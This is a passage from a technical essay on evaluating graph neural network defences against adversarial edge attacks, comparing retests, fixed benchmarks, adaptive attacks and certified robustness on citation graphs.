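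Almost half of the seven defences did worse than the plain GCN under the strongest global attacks, and most of the others were about level with it. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage, in some settings and by less than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. With only two graphs, both citation networks, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

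Models with higher clean accuracy also tended to have a higher RAUC, which Mujkanovic and colleagues interpret as evidence that accuracy and robustness do not conflict for edge attacks. I think this is weak evidence, because the curve used to compute RAUC starts at clean accuracy. If two models lose the same number of correctly classified nodes at every budget, the one with higher clean accuracy will still have the higher RAUC. Plotting clean accuracy against the number of nodes lost would be a better test.

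### A later retest

These results are from 2022, and attacks have improved since. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), Hou, Feng and colleagues retested all seven defences except SVD-GCN. They developed RUNG, a rival defence, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in the others. They ran PGD directly on each defended model and used the same proportions for their five splits.

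The table shows accuracy (%) on Cora ML under global attacks. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies, using linear interpolation between the tested budgets and an MLP accuracy of 65.0%. The area is in the same units as in the worked example.

| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | Falls below the MLP at | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (undefended) | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 15% | 1.25 |
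| GAT (undefended) | 83.5 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 20% | 1.47 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7 | 73.9 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 14% | 1.06 |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 14% | 1.21 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 17% | 1.25 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 76.2 | 70.7 | 61.6 | 16% | 1.41 |
| ProGNN | 85.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 17% | 1.47 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 27% | 2.34 |

Soft-Median-GDC keeps its advantage, with almost twice the GCN's area. GRAND and ProGNN are slightly ahead of the GCN, and Jaccard-GCN and RGCN are behind it. GNNGuard has the same area as the GCN, but its accuracy is lower at small budgets and higher at large ones. The results on this graph broadly match the 2022 findings.

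GAT, which has no defence, does as well as ProGNN here. GAT's area in the table probably overstates its robustness and may mostly reflect a weak attack, because the genetic attack EvA later did far more damage to GAT than gradient attacks had.

The local results are much worse for every defence. With a budget of 20% of the target's degree, the GCN classified 40.7% of targets correctly, GRAND and ProGNN 47.3%, and Soft-Median-GDC 72.7%. At 100%, Soft-Median-GDC still classified 46.7% correctly, while none of the other five exceeded 14%. At 150%, Soft-Median-GDC dropped to 8.0%. This timing makes sense for a defence based on a median, because at 100% an attacker who only adds edges can match the number of genuine neighbours, and a median stops being reliable once outliers make up half of the values.

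The plain area is also a problematic score for local attacks, because an MLP would easily get the highest value. Its accuracy is 73% at every budget, while average accuracy over budgets from 0% to 200% is about 12% for the GCN, 16% for GRAND and 40% for Soft-Median-GDC. Anyone who uses this score should report the MLP's value next to it.

The retest changes how I read GNNGuard's results in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. There, GNNGuard misclassified about 7% of Cora targets after one change, and the GCN misclassified about 27%. In the local retest at 20% of the degree, GNNGuard lost 47% of its correct predictions and the GCN lost 51%. The two studies use different targets and budgets, but those differences affect both models and can hardly explain why GNNGuard's lead almost vanished. The more likely reason is that Hou and colleagues attacked GNNGuard itself. Ngo and colleagues saw little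 change when they aimed one attack directly at GNNGuard, but such an attack may fail if it does not work around GNNGuard's threshold.

Hou and colleagues did not enforce an envelope, and Soft-Median-GDC's local accuracy rises slightly, from 8.0% to 8.7%, when the budget increases from 150% to 200%. The attack at 200% therefore missed a more damaging perturbation.

RUNG kept 65.1% accuracy when 40% of the edges had changed, level with the MLP. Its local accuracy with a 200% attack budget was 69.3%, slightly below the MLP's. RUNG gives no weight to edges between nodes whose representations differ by more than a threshold, which avoids the gradual drift that many outliers cause in a median. These scores are excellent, but RUNG's designers measured them, and an independent adaptive attack would be more informative than further results of this kind.

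### Error bars and significance

Whether a gap between two defences means anything depends on how much the results vary between splits. If two models have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ splits, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

In the global retest with a budget of 10%, Jaccard-GCN is 1.3 points behind the GCN, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.5. The gap is probably real because it is more than three times the standard error of about 0.4 points. In the local retest with a budget of 20%, GRAND is 6.6 points ahead of the GCN, but the standard deviations are 9.0 and 10.2 and the standard error is about 6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The local gap is five times as large as the global one but is much weaker evidence of a real difference, mainly because local tests use few targets.

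If both models use the same splits, the evaluator can do better by taking the difference between their scores on each split and testing whether the average difference is zero. This removes the variation that comes from some splits being harder for every model.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested whether adaptive attacks gave a lower area than transferred perturbations, and found a statistically significant drop in 85% of cases. Some drop was to be expected, because the envelope for adaptive attacks takes the lowest result from many more attempts, so the size of the drop is more important than its significance. The test does not show whether any defence is better than a GCN, which would need a separate comparison.

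Error bars across splits don't cover uncertainty about the attack. Accuracy can differ by no more than half a point across five splits even when a better attack would lower it by ten points. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found such gaps when they used EvA on models whose accuracy under attack had seemed reliably measured.

### Why the GCN needs tuning too

Some papers report a defence's accuracy relative to an undefended model. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for example, plots the accuracy of its defence, CSGNN, minus that of a baseline GCN at each budget. Such a plot is easy to read, but any weakness in the baseline counts as a gain for the defence. If researchers tune the defence carefully but leave the GCN at its default settings, the difference in accuracy reflects both the new idea and the tuning.

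The initial weights of a plain GCN can greatly affect its robustness. Ennadir and colleagues trained the same two-layer GCN on Cora and Citeseer with different initial weights, then attacked it with PGD and Metattack. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution made the model more vulnerable. When the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the edges, the best and worst choices differed by 5 to 15 points, which is more than most of the differences between defences in the retest above.

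Training length also mattered. With more training, clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. A GCN trained to convergence is therefore less robust than one stopped a little earlier. Ennadir and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the damage, which grows with the initial weights and the number of training steps. The basic form of the bound contains a factor of $2^t$ for each layer after $t$ steps, which exceeds $10^{60}$ after 200 steps, so the experiments are much better evidence than the bound.

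Even with a well-tuned GCN, the comparison is between two upper bounds on robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues expect the GCN's bound to be closer to the truth, because many researchers have designed attacks specifically for the GCN, whereas adaptive attacks on defences were still scarce in 2022. A defence that only ties with the GCN may therefore well be less robust, and a small lead could disappear once someone attacks the defence as thoroughly.

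## Deciding between fixed benchmarks and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack can take days to design, and its strength depends on the designer's skill. If one defence keeps 70% accuracy under one team's adaptive attack and another keeps 65% under another team's, the first may score higher only because its attackers tried less hard. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem by running the same attacks on every defence, but those attacks don't exploit how each defence works. Researchers disagree about which kind of test should decide whether a defence is robust.

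### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* was the first attempt at a common robustness test for models that learn from graphs. It assumes an attack on a model that has already been trained and deployed. The attacker sees the whole graph and the training labels, and may query the model a limited number of times, but does not know its architecture, weights or defence. The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* calls this setting black-box, but it would be grey-box by the definition in Ngo and colleagues, because the attacker has labels.

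The defender may use any method to train on a clean graph that excludes the validation and test nodes, and attacks come only after training. This inductive rule fixes a flaw in the 2020 KDD Cup competition, where the test nodes were visible during training, so defenders could memorise the legitimate nodes and pick out the injected ones. The designers left out poisoning because they think the usual limits on how far a poisoned graph may differ from the original make little sense. A defender who has the original graph can train on it, and one who doesn't can't check how much the poisoned graph differs.

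There are two tracks. In the modification track, the attacker may change a set percentage of the edges. In the injection track, the attacker may add a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of edges and with feature values inside a set range. The designers consider injection more realistic, because editing existing nodes requires control over them. (The attack listed as PGD in the modification track changes edges at random and optimises only the features, so it is not the edge attack described earlier.)

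| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree, easy targets | Average degree, hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora (papers) | 2,680 | 5,148 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| grb-citeseer (papers) | 3,191 | 4,172 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| grb-flickr (images) | 89,250 | 449,878 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| grb-reddit (posts) | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 29.2 | 151.0 |
| grb-aminer (papers) | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 2.0 | 13.3 |

The difficulty levels depend on degree. The benchmark ranks all nodes by degree, drops the 5% at each end and divides the rest into three equal groups. It then draws 10% of the graph's nodes from each group as test nodes. "Easy" means easy for the attacker, so the easy targets have the fewest neighbours. A fourth level combines all three.

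Public leaderboards rank defences by a weighted accuracy:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}$$

Here $s_1$ is the accuracy under the most damaging attack, $s_2$ the accuracy under the next one, and so on. In the published example for grb-aminer, $n$ is 6, for five injection attacks and the clean graph, so the most damaging attack has 67% of the weight. This weighting is better than a plain average, but the scores are still too high. An undefended GAT scores 59.4, although the injection attack TDGIA reduces its accuracy to 56.6%.

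The next table gives the accuracy (%) of GAT and RGCN on grb-aminer, with and without two general techniques, layer normalisation and adversarial training. Layer normalisation rescales each node's features and internal values. Adversarial training here can include injecting hostile nodes.

| Model | All targets, clean | All targets, TDGIA | Easy targets, clean | Easy targets, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
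| GAT | 68.0 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| GAT with layer normalisation | 68.5 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 43.9 |
| RGCN | 65.9 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 56.1 |
| GAT with adversarial training | 67.9 | 67.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

Even the undefended GAT lost less than one point on the hard targets. The two general techniques did better than the dedicated defences across the five graphs, and the designers recommend them as baselines. SVD-GCN and GNNGuard could not run on the large graphs because their code needed the full adjacency matrix. No model came first on every graph, so the designers advise considering the graph when judging a model's robustness.

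The adversarially trained GAT lost only 0.2 points of accuracy under the strongest of the five attacks, and under three of the others its accuracy was slightly higher than on the clean graph. It may be close to immune, or the attacks may be badly matched to it, since they used a surrogate model or no model. The leaderboard results cannot show which explanation is right, and once the top entry loses almost no accuracy, the leaderboard can no longer measure progress in defences.

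The designers promised in 2021 to keep the leaderboards up to date and to accept new attacks and defences through an online form, but this does not show that the leaderboards are current. Anyone who cites a ranking should give its date and list the attacks behind it, because a single stronger attack would receive more than two-thirds of the weight in the score.

### The dispute over what the attacker knows

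The main arguments for fixed tests are that they are realistic and make results comparable. Ngo and colleagues want to measure robustness in practice, where neither side has access to the other's model or strategy. They use the same surrogate for an attack whichever model it targets, because a real attacker may not know which model the victim is running. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* adds that earlier papers used different data sets, splits and limits, so their results can't be compared. It also argues that tailoring a perturbation to one defence may weaken it against others. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place would want a perturbation that works against most of them.

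Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that an attack made without knowledge of the defence only tests whether the defence suppresses a narrow set of perturbations. In their own attacks, the most harmful changes differed greatly between defences. The best attacks on SVD-GCN linked nodes with very many neighbours, while those on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC deleted more edges than attacks on the other models did. No single perturbation is therefore likely to defeat every defence, and a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks will probably miss the weak point of a new design. In their experiments, the usual tests overstated robustness by about 40% on average, measured by the area score.

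They also consider attackers with full knowledge useful in practice, because a model that withstands them probably has fewer weaknesses for a less informed attacker to find.

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* accepts part of this criticism. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, and concludes that a general defence should keep some of its robustness when attackers learn something about it. Its solution is to run many attacks on each defence. But if ten attacks all link the target to papers with no words in common, Jaccard-GCN will stop all ten, and an attacker who has read about the filter will still get past it.

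Kerckhoffs's principle does not fully support the other side either. A cryptographic system has a key that stays secret, and the closest equivalent in a GNN is its trained weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues give their evasion attackers those weights, which is more than the principle requires. A test that follows it more closely would let the attacker train a separate copy of the defence and compute the perturbation on that copy. Their poisoning tests already come close to this, since the final model is trained after the attack, so the attacker can't know its weights. For evasion, such a test would need only one extra training run and would answer the objection that real attackers never see the model.

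### GNNGuard in both kinds of test

Whether GNNGuard counts as a strong defence depends on which side of the dispute is right. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, it was the best defence on homophilic graphs. With one change per target, it misclassified 5.0% of targets under evasion attacks and 5.9% under poisoning attacks, averaged over three graphs and seven attacks. In the 2022 adaptive tests, only two defences kept an advantage over a GCN, and GNNGuard was not one of them. In the later retest by Hou and colleagues, its area score on Cora ML equalled the GCN's.

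The defence relies on the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between two nodes' representations, which in the first layer are simply their features. The version that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked computes

$$S_{ij} = A_{ij}\, C_{ij}\, \mathbf 1[C_{ij} \ge 0.1]$$

so it removes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the others by similarity. It then divides each row by its sum and applies an exponential function to the edges that remain.

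Suppose a target has two genuine neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.2. If an attacker links it to a node with a similarity of 0.05, GNNGuard deletes the edge and the change has no effect. If the new neighbour has a similarity of 0.3, its share of the row is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, compared with 0.29 for each genuine neighbour. The exponential step turns these shares into weights of 1.54 for the false edge and 1.33 for each genuine one, before later steps smooth the weights over layers and adjust them for degree.

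The strongest attacks on GNNGuard did exploit this, as they connected nodes with very similar features. Attacks computed on an undefended GCN have no reason to do so. That could explain the difference in results, but the two studies also differ in other ways:

| | Benchmark of 2026 | Adaptive study of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Model used to find the perturbation | An undefended surrogate | GNNGuard itself, with repaired gradients |
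| Budget | One to five changes per target | Up to 200% of the target's degree, or 15% of all edges |
| Targets | 50 correctly classified nodes, most with extreme margins or degrees | 120 nodes from six degree groups, or the whole test set |
| Tuning of the GCN | For clean accuracy | For clean accuracy and robustness |
| Graphs | Cora, Citeseer and PubMed | Cora ML and a smaller version of Citeseer |

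The budget is unlikely to be the main cause. With five changes per target, which is more than the number of neighbours most Cora nodes have, GNNGuard's rate was still only 17.6%, while undefended models averaged about 52%. If larger budgets alone erased GNNGuard's lead, it should have shrunk much more by that point. Tuning may account for part of the gap, because a GCN tuned for robustness is harder to outperform. The choice of targets affects both models, though each had its own set of 50.

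The source of the perturbation is therefore the most likely explanation, but no one has tested it separately. An evaluator could do so by running greedy brute force directly on GNNGuard with the 2026 benchmark's targets and budgets. That attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients from the similarity threshold could not affect it. If GNNGuard's rate stayed near 5%, it would deserve its reputation.

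### The comparison of fixed and adaptive PR-BCD

Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on defended models. They compared it with PR-BCD computed on a fixed surrogate and called the difference marginal. If adapting an attack generally made so little difference, the case for adaptive tests would be much weaker.

The comparison covers only two defences, ElasticGNN and RGCN. Contrary to the earlier reading, it therefore provides no evidence that GNNGuard withstands a direct attack.

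It is also somewhat unclear which results belong to which version. The main text uses "NA" for the non-adaptive attack, but one table caption uses it for the adaptive one. This matters for RGCN on Cora, where the two versions differ most. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified in evasion.

| Changes per target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD (NA) | 32.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
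| PR-BCD | 27.7 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 62.9 |

If the main text is right, the adaptive attack with two changes did almost nine points less damage than the fixed one. In that case, the adaptive search must have missed better perturbations, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use the surrogate's perturbation, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker than the fixed one. If the caption is right, adapting the attack gained almost nine points, which isn't marginal. On Citeseer and PubMed, the two versions never differed by more than two points in evasion, for either defence.

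RGCN is also a poor choice for measuring how much adapting an attack helps. RGCN and an undefended GCN had the same average misclassification rate on Cora, so perturbations computed on a GCN already worked well against RGCN. An adaptive attack gains most where the fixed attack fails, as it did against GNNGuard.

Ngo and colleagues also adapted the attack only slightly. They ran PR-BCD on the defended model, which is the third of the six steps described earlier, but they do not describe repairing gradients, changing the loss or tuning the search for either defence. For RGCN, this should have been nearly enough, since Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a direct gradient attack on it was already strong in evasion, so a weak result there suggests a poor search. For poisoning, the attack did not take gradients through training, so it could not account for how the perturbation would change the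 retrained model.

The comparison therefore doesn't show whether adaptive attacks are worth the effort. With little extra work, the evaluator could make it more informative by counting a target as lost whenever either version of the attack succeeded. The combined success rate could not be lower than the fixed attack's, and any increase would be due to the adaptive version.

### Reusing stored attacks

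Mujkanovic and colleagues also offer a middle option between a fixed benchmark and a new adaptive attack. They published the perturbed graphs from their study so that others can test new defences on them. They compare this to a unit test in software, a quick check that a program should pass before closer examination. Testing against evasion requires only running the trained model on each graph, while testing against poisoning requires only retraining the model on each graph.

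To test how well such graphs transfer between models, they applied the strongest global attack on each model to all the others. The models were seven defences and a GCN, each tested on Cora ML under evasion and poisoning. In 15 of these 16 cases, the attack designed for a model damaged it more than any attack designed for another. Attacks designed for other models could still be strong, particularly those made for ProGNN. For poisoning, the stronger of the attacks on RGCN and ProGNN was close to the best choice against every model, and adding attacks on Soft-Median-GDC helped only slightly.

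A defence that loses its advantage on even one of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, and the evaluator can learn this without designing an attack. Passing proves much less. For example, if someone invented SVD-GCN today and tested it on the collection without the graphs made for it, it would partly pass, because the attack that reduces its accuracy to below 24% relies on a weakness that the other models don't share.

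The collection has two further limits. Its evasion graphs come from transductive tests, so a defence that stored the clean graph would pass all of them. The poisoning graphs don't have this problem. Both sets are also public, so researchers could tune a defence until it passed. Passing would then show only that the defence resists these perturbations. Evaluators should therefore fix a defence's settings before running the collection.

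### Certificates as a lower bound

Certificates give a lower bound on worst-case robustness that doesn't depend on anyone's skill in designing attacks. Many certificates for poisoning use voting. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* describes the method for labels, which splits the training labels into $k$ parts, trains one classifier on each and predicts the class with the most votes. A node's features determine which part its label goes into, so changing one label affects one part and at most one vote.

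Let $c$ be the winning class and $n_c$ its number of votes. The prediction cannot change after $r$ label flips if

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf 1[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The last term covers ties, which go to the lower-numbered class. With 50 votes for the winner and 20 for the runner-up, 14 label flips can at worst change the count to 36 against 34, so the winner is safe against any 14 flips.

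The same argument works for edges. Adding or deleting an edge affects one part, and moving an edge affects two. This guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot change the features, because they determine which part each edge goes into.

Splitting the training data into more parts, $k$, allows a larger certified budget, up to about $k/2$, but leaves each classifier with less data. Image datasets can be large enough to allow this. An earlier study split 50,000 training images into 1,000 parts and certified 50% accuracy against 392 label flips. On Cora-ML, with 40% of the nodes labelled, 281 parts would have an average of only four labels each, fewer than the seven classes. Even with 80 parts, the vote of GCNs was only about 40% accurate on clean data, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

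Splitting edges has a similar drawback. When Cora-ML is split into more than 50 parts, the graphs have almost no edges left, and the classifiers become about as accurate as an MLP. An MLP is immune to edge changes, so the certificate then offers no advantage. The paper reduces both problems by adding pseudo-labels and artificial edges to each part. It generates pseudo-labels separately within each part, so a poisoned label still affects only one vote.

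Other recent certificates cover more types of change. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses the same kind of vote margin to certify predictions against arbitrary perturbations of the graph. Its guarantee holds with certainty, unlike those of the smoothing certificates mentioned earlier. *AGNNCert* (2025) reports certificates for up to 200 changed edges in node classification and up to 25 in graph classification. One of its parameters trades accuracy for robustness. Since 200 is the largest perturbation for which it could still certify predictions, a reader also needs the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified at that size.

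Vote-based certificates may also greatly understate the vote's true robustness. The proof assumes that every flipped label moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, but a classifier with several other labels may not change its prediction at all. The certificate also applies only to the vote, not to a single GNN trained in the usual way. Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences they tested don't have one.

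### Matching the test to the claim

The table lists claims that a paper might make about a defence, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It does better than other defences against standard attacks | A fixed benchmark with the same targets, budgets and tuning effort for all |
| It resists attackers who know the method but not the weights | Adaptive attacks computed on separately trained copies of the defence |
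| It resists attackers who know everything about it | Strong adaptive attacks on the defence itself, preferably by outsiders, though a better attack may still refute the claim |
| It is not robust in the worst case | One damaging perturbation within the budget, from any source |
| No attack within a stated budget can change a prediction | A certificate for that budget and type of change |
| It is more robust than a GCN in the worst case | Certified accuracy above the GCN's accuracy under some attack with the same budget |

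The last claim is the hardest to support, because no number of failed attacks on the defence can prove it. Stronger attacks on the GCN help, because each one lowers the accuracy that the defence's certified accuracy must exceed.
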